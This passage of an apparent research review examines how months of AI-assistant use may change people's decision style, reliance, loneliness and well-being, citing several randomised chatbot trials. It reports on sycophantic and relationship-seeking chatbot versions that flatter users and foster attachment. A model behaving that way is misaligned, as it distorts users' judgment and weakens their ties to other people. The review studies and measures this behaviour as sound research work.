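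Liu and colleagues suspect that the effect grows over time. If unaided work feels harder after each use, people will ask for help more often, which will make unaided work feel harder still. But this loop would have to outweigh the practice people get in everyday life. Hanna, for example, still has to meet payroll deadlines and deal with angry colleagues, whatever her assistant does for her.

The effect would also have to spread from one kind of difficulty to others. In all three experiments, people gave up on the same sort of problem that the AI had just solved for them. Nobody tested whether help with fractions made people give up sooner on a reading passage, and a quarrel with a sister is even less like fractions than a reading passage is. Researchers could test for this spread fairly easily by helping people with fractions one day and giving them Notebaert's impossible anagrams the next.

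## Decision style and reliance on advice

Suppose the smaller firm gives Hanna until Friday to answer. She could compare the two salaries and pension schemes, go with her gut, ring a friend, leave the email unopened until Thursday night, or say yes on the spot. Most people do each of these occasionally, but a person's decision style is what they do habitually.

The most widely used measure is the General Decision Making Style questionnaire, which Scott and Bruce published in 1995. People rate 25 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists the five styles with a sample statement for each, taken from UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*.

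| Style | How the person tends to decide | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Searches thoroughly and weighs the options logically | "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way." |
| Intuitive | Relies on hunches and feelings | "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition." |
| Dependent | Looks for advice and direction from others | "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people." |
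| Avoidant | Postpones and avoids decisions | "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on." |
| Spontaneous | Wants to get the decision over with quickly | "I generally make snap decisions." |

Everyone gets a score on all five styles, so Hanna could be both highly rational and highly dependent.

Scott and Bruce described a decision style as a learned habit, not a personality trait, which suggests that people could unlearn it. Scores on their questionnaire are fairly stable over weeks. When 137 Spanish students filled in a translated version twice, two months apart, the agreement between their scores ranged across the styles from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. There is little evidence on longer periods.

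The questionnaire's dependent statements are about consulting other people, so they don't capture reliance on AI. If Hanna started asking her assistant instead of her friends, her dependent score could fall while she relied on advice more than ever. This could easily happen, since *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more inclined to confide in an AI. Researchers would have to reword the statements to cover AI.

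### Delegation and dependence

Asking for advice more often isn't bad in itself. UBC Sauder lists how decision styles correlate with a test of how well people make decisions and with an inventory of how their past decisions turned out. The dependent style, which means relying on other people's advice, has no significant correlation with either. The rational style goes with slightly better results on both (0.22 and 0.21), while the avoidant style (−0.21 and −0.29) and the spontaneous style (−0.29 and −0.33) go with worse results.

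This may be because people score high on the dependent style for different reasons. In *Decision-making styles in the context of colorectal cancer screening*, the dependent style correlates at 0.25 with the rational style and at 0.50 with the avoidant style. Some people probably ask for advice because they are thorough, and others because they would rather not decide. The statements used to measure the style also mix using advice with needing it. The version in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) includes one statement about using other people's advice and another about often needing their assistance, but someone who uses advice may be able to decide without it.

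A study of pharmaceutical professionals who had recently changed roles is closer to Hanna's situation. Those with a more dependent style tended to end up in jobs that suited them less, unless they also scored high on the rational style, so how people use advice seems to matter more than whether they ask for it.

So we can learn little from a change in how often Hanna consults her assistant. She is delegating sensibly if she can still decide for herself when the assistant is wrong or unavailable, and either its advice is good or the effort she saves is worth more than what she loses. If she has become unable or unwilling to decide without it, she is dependent on it.

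In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish asking an AI for a decision ("Should I take the job?") from asking for help in making one ("How should I compare these offers?"). They say people use the AI as an oracle when they ask it to decide for them, give a moral verdict, interpret someone else's intentions or write a message for them. In 140,000 prompts from chat histories donated by 52 people, such requests made up a growing share of subjective personal questions. The participants underestimated how often they made these requests, and many were unhappy when they saw the figures.

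This is some of the best evidence that people's habits of asking change with use, but it comes from only 52 volunteers, and the histories don't show what they did with the answers. AI models also improved over these years, so asking them for more may have been reasonable. Asking for a verdict can also help people work out what they want. Cheng, Lam and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they already wanted. Hanna might read "take the job", feel disappointed, and realise that she wants to stay.

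### Saying "I don't know"

A good decision-maker also has to notice when they don't know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always suspend judgment by leaving the answer blank or writing that they didn't know.

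A randomly chosen group could also see an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers picked partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without the AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions and people with it on 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for suspending judgment. One experiment asked people how confident they were after each question. Another reminded them of the payments with each question, and the last also gave these reminders but showed the AI's answer automatically.

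| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Suspended judgment, no AI | Suspended judgment, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

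Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. At the rates in the table, paid participants in the confidence experiment would have lost about 1 cent a question without the AI and 6 cents with it. They didn't expect to do worse with the AI, as their average confidence was 74 out of 100 with it and 38 without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that, or even which model they were using. Stronger models got most of these questions right in many of the researchers' checks, so trusting an AI on film trivia was a reasonable policy that happened to fail here. The effect of paying for accuracy is better evidence of carelessness. Participants who were paid for correct answers asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right, so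 at least some of the others were deferring because it was easy.

The results also don't establish a change in disposition. Nobody took the AI away to see whether people went back to saying "I don't know". Among unpaid people without the AI, the rate of suspended judgment was only 17% in the experiment with confidence ratings, compared with 32% to 44% in the others. The researchers suspect that asking about confidence encouraged guessing. If so, the rate depends heavily on the situation.

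Here the AI made people commit sooner, whereas part of the worry about comfort is that Hanna will put decisions off. It is far from certain that this effect would carry over to job offers, but if it did, she would become less avoidant and more spontaneous.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish two ways of handing over thinking. In cognitive offloading, a person gives one step to a tool and keeps reasoning, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

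Shaw and Nave tested for surrender using problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, while another 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

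People with access to ChatGPT consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Overall, those with access solved 71% of the problems when ChatGPT's answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people working alone. Those with access were also more confident overall, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65.

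The 80% figure overstates the effect, because people working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, and ChatGPT's wrong answers were the ones many people would have reached anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Averaged across right and wrong advice, people with ChatGPT solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

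It's also hard to tell surrender from persuasion in these data, because someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

A second experiment, with 485 people, found the same pattern when some of them had only 30 seconds per problem. In a third, with 450 people, a randomly chosen group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. That group rejected 42% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They seem to have learned when to delegate, though they still accepted more than half the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Hanna would get no such feedback on a job she turned down.

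In these experiments, people who trusted AI more used it more, and people who enjoy effortful thinking generally used it less. Because of this selection effect, a survey could find that heavy AI users deliberate less than other people even if using AI had not changed how much anyone deliberates.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Many of the questions people bring to an assistant, unlike puzzles, have no right answer. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million real Claude conversations from a single week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the *potential* for each of these three problems.

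One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. For value judgments, "mild" meant that the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion, and "severe" that they systematically left moral judgment to it. For actions, "severe" meant that they handed over many decisions across different parts of life. In a check, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

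Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though still above one in 10,000. At these rates, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations could greatly inflate the count. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

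In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the worrying ones got higher ratings than average overall. But ratings were much lower than average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, presumably because those users hadn't noticed anything wrong.

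None of this can show a lasting change in a person. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens in a situation, and say it can occur without any loss of ability. They also looked at each conversation separately. In the rated conversations, worrying cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings or because users had become more open about their problems.

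Linking each person's conversations, as Cheng, Lam and colleagues did, would help with some of this. But a log contains only the decisions that someone brought to the assistant. Hanna may settle ten other things that week without asking, so her log can't show whether she has become less able or less willing to decide alone.

### Small decisions and large ones

Suppose Hanna lets her assistant choose her lunches, her route to work and the wording of her emails, but decides for herself about jobs, money and family. This seems sensible, and a simple calculation shows why. Let *q* be the chance that she picks the option she would later be happier with, *a* the assistant's chance of doing so, and *c* what it is worth to her not to have to decide. If a wrong choice would cost her *S*, handing the decision over loses her (*q* − *a*)*S* on average. As long as she is the better judge, she should therefore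 delegate whenever

*S* < *c*/(*q* − *a*)

In a hypothetical case, a user is right 80% of the time, her assistant is right 70% of the time, and avoiding a decision is worth £2 to her. She should let the assistant make any decision where a mistake would cost less than £20.

Now suppose she gets out of practice and is right only 72% of the time. The threshold rises to £100, so she should delegate much more. Each step is reasonable given her abilities at the time, yet she ends up dependent. But if her skill doesn't change and a better assistant is right 78% of the time, the threshold also rises to £100. Her behaviour would look the same in both cases, and only a test of how well she decides alone could distinguish them.

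The main question is therefore whether small decisions keep people in practice for large ones, and nobody seems to have tested it. Liu and colleagues found that people solved fewer problems alone after an AI had helped them, but the problems were of the same kind as those the AI had helped with. Cheng, Lam and colleagues worry that people will lose practice in facing ambiguous situations where values are at stake. Some small decisions, such as whether to text a sister tonight, offer this practice, while others, such as which route to take to work, offer hardly any.

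A series of small decisions can also settle a large one. Suppose Hanna has fallen out with her sister and lets her assistant decide every evening whether she should text her. If it usually suggests waiting, then after three months those small decisions may have mostly settled whether the sisters make up, even if Hanna thinks she has kept that decision for herself.

Sharma and colleagues rate seeking direction on minor decisions as mild at most. But one of their examples of severe dependence is a group of users who asked Claude things like "should I shower or eat first". The case is alarming because these users said they couldn't function without the answers.

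### Decision style over months

No published study seems to have measured people's decision style before and after months of using an AI assistant. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and that the longer ones mostly track how much people trust and rely on the AI rather than how well they reason without it.

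Some studies have come close to measuring how decision style changes with AI use. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* included the decision-style questionnaire, but in a survey people took before using the system. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed people for a year and asked about dependence on AI, problematic use and loneliness, but its listed measures don't include decision style.

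Researchers can measure decision-making over such periods. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (2017) tested how well people made decisions at age 19 and again at age 30. Tests like these, taken without help, would avoid the problem with the questionnaire's wording and could show whether someone who asks an assistant more often has also become worse at deciding alone.

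## Trials that assign people to an assistant for weeks

Most experiments on AI advice last a single session. Four research teams have instead randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, or to none, for three or four weeks. That is much shorter than Hanna's six months, but long enough to see whether an effect grows, stays level or fades with continued use.

### How the trials varied the chatbot

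The largest trial, by Kirk and colleagues, compared warm and cold models. In it, 2,028 British adults signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model with one of five levels of relationship-seeking, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model that either did or did not remember earlier chats.

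The researchers set the dose with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer until it can choose the next word. Kirk and colleagues trained one extra list, the vector *v*, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a warm reply with a cold one. If *h* is the list that a middle layer produces, the steered model carries on from

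*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the replies are chatty and personal, and the model claims feelings and experiences of its own. At λ = −1, they are distant and businesslike. At 0, the model behaves as usual.

The trial used a steering vector instead of instructions to make models warm, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In tests, requests to change their manner partway through a chat shifted the instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and the steered models by less than a quarter of a point. However, the warmer versions were also much more sycophantic on standard tests, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

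In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with its users but kept its instructions on tone the same. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about situations where they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers expected even an uninstructed GPT-4o to lean toward agreement, so they added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral version's replies.

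Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They varied whether people typed or spoke, how engaging the chatbot's voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended, but had no comparison group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle.

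### Whether the appeal wears off

In Kirk's trial, people found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points to 4. Only about half of that drop came from people tiring of the warm models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session; the rest came from people growing to like the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19. Users rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout the month.

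The lift in mood also shrank. People felt about 2.5 points better after a chat with a warm model than after one with a cold model, adjusting for their mood beforehand. But mood after warm chats fell by 0.12 points per session, with no clear decline after cold ones. Guingrich and Graziano also cite an older three-week study in which 118 users came to like the chatbot Mitsuku less.

Agreement may stay appealing for longer than friendliness. In Ibrahim's trial, people assigned to the sycophantic or neutral version felt slightly more understood by it over the weeks. The increase was steeper with the sycophantic version, even though neither version stored information between sessions.

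Kirk and colleagues found the opposite on a similar measure, with scores falling by 1.7 points a week across all doses. Their measure also covered feeling connected to the AI, and half of their participants debated policy instead of discussing their own lives. The two teams also used different models, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels and choose which to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. But participants had exchanged only three turns with each version, and in Kirk's trial the warm models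 proved less appealing over time than first impressions suggested.

### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. People usually want what they like, but a gambler may feel driven to play games they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in how people felt about their chatbot.

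Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers call this sadness separation distress, and it was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all doses, and rose faster with warmer models. People were becoming sadder to leave the warm models while finding them less engaging.

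Much of this apparent cumulative effect may have a simpler explanation. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending permanently rather than pausing for the weekend. Someone could be equally attached to the model in weeks three and four and still be sadder at the end of week four.

After the last session, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people had only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of chats as after one session. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily chats may already like chatbots more.

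In the two studies, repeated use also seems to affect how much people want AI companionship in future. After a month of daily use, people with warm models rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek it than people with cold models did. In the single-session study, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both differences are between randomly assigned groups, so keener volunteers are less of a problem here.

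The difference in timing is a bigger problem. The daily users answered questions on the last day of their trial, and the others answered a month after their only chat. A single chat might have had just as large an effect on the day it took place, and the effect of daily use might have vanished a month later. To find out whether that effect lasted, the researchers would have had to question the daily users again after a break.

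Kirk and colleagues also sorted the daily users into four groups by whether their liking and their separation distress had each risen or fallen over the month. For 23%, distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. Random drift in everyone's ratings would have put about a quarter of people in each group, so this result doesn't mean that 23% of people were becoming dependent.

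The comparison between models is more informative. One additional person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 people who had both a warm model and personal topics instead of neither.

The evidence for the one in 23 figure is fairly weak, because the researchers tested only for an increase, and a test for a change in either direction would have given a borderline result. The result also partly repeats the finding on engagement. Liking fell for warm models and rose for cold ones, so more users of warm models would be in a group with falling liking, regardless of any change in their distress.

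Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants four weeks after the trial whether they had continued. Of the 65 people from the Replika group who replied, 14 had used it after the trial and 6 were still using it. Of the 65 who had played word games, 40 had kept playing. Wordle is hard to compete with, and some people may have switched from Replika to another chatbot, but few seem to have formed a Replika habit after three weeks of daily chats.

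### The most appealing dose

In Kirk's trial, engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The averages for warm models therefore understate the effect of a moderately warm model, because they combine the most appealing dose with one that put some people off.

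Commercial models have been moving toward that dose. Kirk and colleagues sent 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered model to the peak.

If users' ratings are driving the trend, developers have a reason to continue to 0.5 but no further. That explanation is a guess, though. The scores also come from single replies to prompts that AI models generated to test for this behaviour, and models may show less of it in ordinary use.

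### Friends and family

An agreeable assistant might make other people seem like hard work, and Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence of this. People given the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people given the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent no less time with others than the neutral group did.

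The researchers think people were comparing the chatbot with their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. But the researchers randomized only which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so this part of the argument rests on a correlation.

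The result for social satisfaction is also tentative because the researchers had planned to measure it only as an exploratory outcome. The question about satisfaction appeared only in the surveys between the first and last, which people without a chatbot didn't take, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The difference is also an average over the three weeks, so it doesn't show that satisfaction kept falling.

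People with the sycophantic version still preferred to ask friends and family rather than the assistant for advice, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral version. This difference appeared early in the trial and stayed about the same.

Some of these effects appear after a single conversation. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem once with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). One soothing chat about the quarrel could therefore make Hanna's call to her sister seem both harder and less necessary. Because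 each person had only one chat, the experiment doesn't show whether repeated chats would strengthen these effects.

However, three weeks of agreement from the assistant had no detectable effect (*d* = 0.01) on intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. People also did not start to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. If constant validation inflated people's opinion of their own judgment, the effect should have appeared first on these measures.

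Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness, social health or relationships. But their trial had only about 78 people in each group at the end, which gave it about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20 SD.

Guingrich and Graziano did find that Replika users wanted social connection more than word-game players did after one week and after two (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not after three. They interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But they only asked participants whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment, which a chatbot might also provide. The word games may also have taken people's minds off wanting company.

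In their trial, people who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were not clearly related to how human-like they found it. Users may therefore sincerely report that a chatbot has changed their friendships when there has been no measurable change.

### Well-being and personal conversations

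Kirk and colleagues found no benefit of warmth to well-being, and the null result is strong. After a month, users of warm and cold models had the same emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being) to within about 0.05 SD either way. Their social health did not clearly differ either. The warm models made people feel better after each chat, but this improvement did not last to the end of the month.

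The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to personal topics finished with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those assigned to UK policy. Compared with people in the single-session study, the policy group was better off and the personal group about the same, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than causing harm. This interpretation again relies on comparing two studies that people joined by choice.

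In Fang's trial, neither the assigned topic nor the way people talked to the chatbot significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But with roughly 330 people per topic, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.2 SD, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores. It could easily have missed an effect as small as Kirk's.

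People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, but pre-existing differences between heavier and lighter users could explain that. An early version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* adjusted its comparisons between conditions for how long people had used the chatbot. Because people settled on their level of use after the researchers had assigned them a chatbot, this adjustment can undo the randomisation. Someone who talks a lot to a dull chatbot may differ from someone who talks a lot to an engaging one.

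Fang's trial also had no group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano note that its participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but the same might have happened to people who didn't use a chatbot.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports from the same trial that the assigned topic did affect people's willingness to take personal issues to an AI. Attitudes to AI seem to shift much more easily than well-being. In Kirk's trial, warm models moved people 14.5 points toward seeing their AI as a friend instead of a tool and 4.9 points toward believing that AI systems are really conscious, but did not change their well-being.

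A newer and much larger trial found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those assigned to the conversations became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. They also rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

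The effects may well be small. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan for the trial, set a target sample large enough to detect differences of about 0.06 SD, the size of the topic effect in Kirk's trial. Small effects would explain why smaller trials have found nothing. They would also fit with Ibrahim's finding that time with others didn't change, because Ibrahim compared two chatbots, whereas the French trial compared having daily chats with not having them.

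It is less clear that the AI itself was the cause, because the control group had no daily task. Writing about your worries every day might make you dwell on them even if nothing replies. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial that included a daily writing task for comparison. It assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The AI did no better than the journal, but there was no evidence that it made anyone lonelier.

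Beneficial effects can also grow over time. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being. Its users reported more positive feelings than a control group, by 0.23 SD after four weeks and 0.33 SD after six. The increase between weeks four and six is too small to be sure of on its own, but the gap between the groups did grow over the whole trial. Because Flourish is designed for well-being, the trial provides little evidence about how an ordinary assistant affects someone who tells it about their day.

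### What grew, what stayed level and what faded

The table lists the outcomes that the trials measured often enough to show a course over time. Points are on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Trial | Course over the weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at the end of the week's chats | Kirk and colleagues | Grew by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the last week |
| Reliance on the AI, personal versus policy topics | Kirk and colleagues | Gap grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points |
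| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts, personal versus policy topics | Kirk and colleagues | Gap grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | Grew slightly, and faster with the sycophantic version than the neutral one |
| Leaning toward AI over close others for advice, sycophantic versus neutral | Ibrahim and colleagues | Appeared early and stayed level |
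| Seeing the AI as a friend, warm versus cold | Kirk and colleagues | Appeared within a week and stayed level |
| Finding the AI engaging, warm versus cold | Kirk and colleagues | Gap faded from 11 to 4 points |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | Kirk and colleagues | Fell by 1.7 points a week |
| Wanting company, Replika versus word games | Guingrich and Graziano | Present on days 7 and 14, gone by day 21 |

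The growing gaps in reliance and in sharing personal thoughts are the best evidence here of a cumulative effect. Participants were randomly assigned topics to discuss, and the gaps widened over four weekly measurements. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because someone who debates UK policy with a chatbot gets little advice to act on and has little that is personal to share. That would explain why there was a gap in the first week, but not why it grew.

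An effect that stays level is harder to interpret. Each chat may have an effect that fades within days, so that daily use soon only replaces what is lost. In the simple model of accumulation, an effect that reaches 90% of its ceiling in a week must lose more than a quarter of its size each day. Alternatively, the first few chats may have changed people's minds permanently and the later ones added nothing. Both explanations would produce the same results for as long as people keep chatting. If Hanna stopped, her view of the assistant as a friend would be gone within two weeks if the effect fades, but would still be there a year later if the change was permanent.

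The results reported from the four trials don't show whether these attitudes lasted after people stopped using the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano asked about social health and the desire for connection in their four-week follow-up, but the only follow-up result they report is whether people kept using Replika or playing the games. In Kirk's trial, the researchers measured well-being only before and after the month, so the small effect of personal topics could have appeared in the first week or the last.

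The trials also added little to people's daily lives. A third of Kirk's participants had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Ten minutes a day with a research chatbot may not change much for someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening.

### Risk tolerance, resilience and decision style

None of the four trials measured risk tolerance or decision style, and none measured resilience properly. The French trial's plan doesn't include any of the three either. But a few of the questions come close to measuring them.

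Kirk's questions about reliance come closest to measuring decision style. The researchers asked people whether they wished they could talk to the AI about "problems or decisions" between sessions, which is much like a statement from the dependent style reworded for AI. They also asked whether people had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Warm models raised the combined score by 2.7 points over cold ones, and personal topics raised it by more. But both questions concern only the chatbot people were using at the time. A person could want to consult it and still be able to decide alone, and the researchers never asked anyone to make a decision without it.

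The conversations in Ibrahim's trial were about steps that people might regret, which made them suitable for studying risk. People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one. The researchers did not end the trial by giving everyone a new dilemma without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people became bolder or more timid in general.

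One of the 18 statements on Guingrich and Graziano's social health scale, "I am able to handle things when they go wrong", comes close to measuring resilience. They averaged it with statements about friendships and spare time, so any effect on it would have been hard to see. Kirk and colleagues unintentionally came closer to measuring resilience by recording symptoms of anxiety and depression in about 1,800 people before and after the month. If they had also asked what had gone wrong in those people's lives during that time, they could have calculated stressor reactivity, the measure of resilience that Kalisch and colleagues recommend.

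## Studies that follow users for months or take the assistant away

The four trials lasted a month at most. Longer studies mostly follow people who chose how much to use AI, and a few others ask people to stop using it and record what changes. Nearly all of them measured loneliness rather than risk tolerance, resilience or decision style, so they matter here mainly as evidence on whether changes in users build up and last. A study by Ehsan and colleagues, cited in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, comes closer to decision style. It followed cancer specialists for a year and found that immediate performance gains from AI could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. This could reflect a lost skill rather than a change in how the specialists generally make decisions.

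### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. Each time, participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for example for company or for advice on life decisions (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in any one survey, and average use did not clearly change over the year.

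People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also tended to use chatbots more later, but greater use did not predict a loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable trait and so harder to change. If that is right, social use of chatbots affected how people had recently felt but not their more stable sense of connection. The result for isolation may instead be partly due to chance, since it relies on a single question and an exploratory analysis.

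### What a cross-lagged analysis can show

Psychologists usually study such two-way links with a cross-lagged analysis, which tests whether each of two things predicts later changes in the other. In the simplest version, *L*ₜ is a person's loneliness in survey *t*, *U*ₜ is their chatbot use, and the researchers estimate

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *aL*ₜ + *bU*ₜ + error

*U*ₜ₊₁ = *cU*ₜ + *dL*ₜ + error

The number *b* shows whether heavier users end up lonelier than lighter users who were equally lonely at the start. This improves on a single survey, which cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

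But *b* can be positive even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose some people are lonelier than others year after year, and these people also tend to use chatbots a little more. A single survey measures long-term loneliness imperfectly, because answers also reflect how the last few months went. Chatbot use then gives some extra information about who is lonely in the long run, which helps predict the next survey's loneliness score. If stable differences between people make up half the variation in both loneliness and chatbot use, the stable parts of the two correlate at 0.2, and the rest is random, *b* is about 0.05 SD even though neither affects the other.

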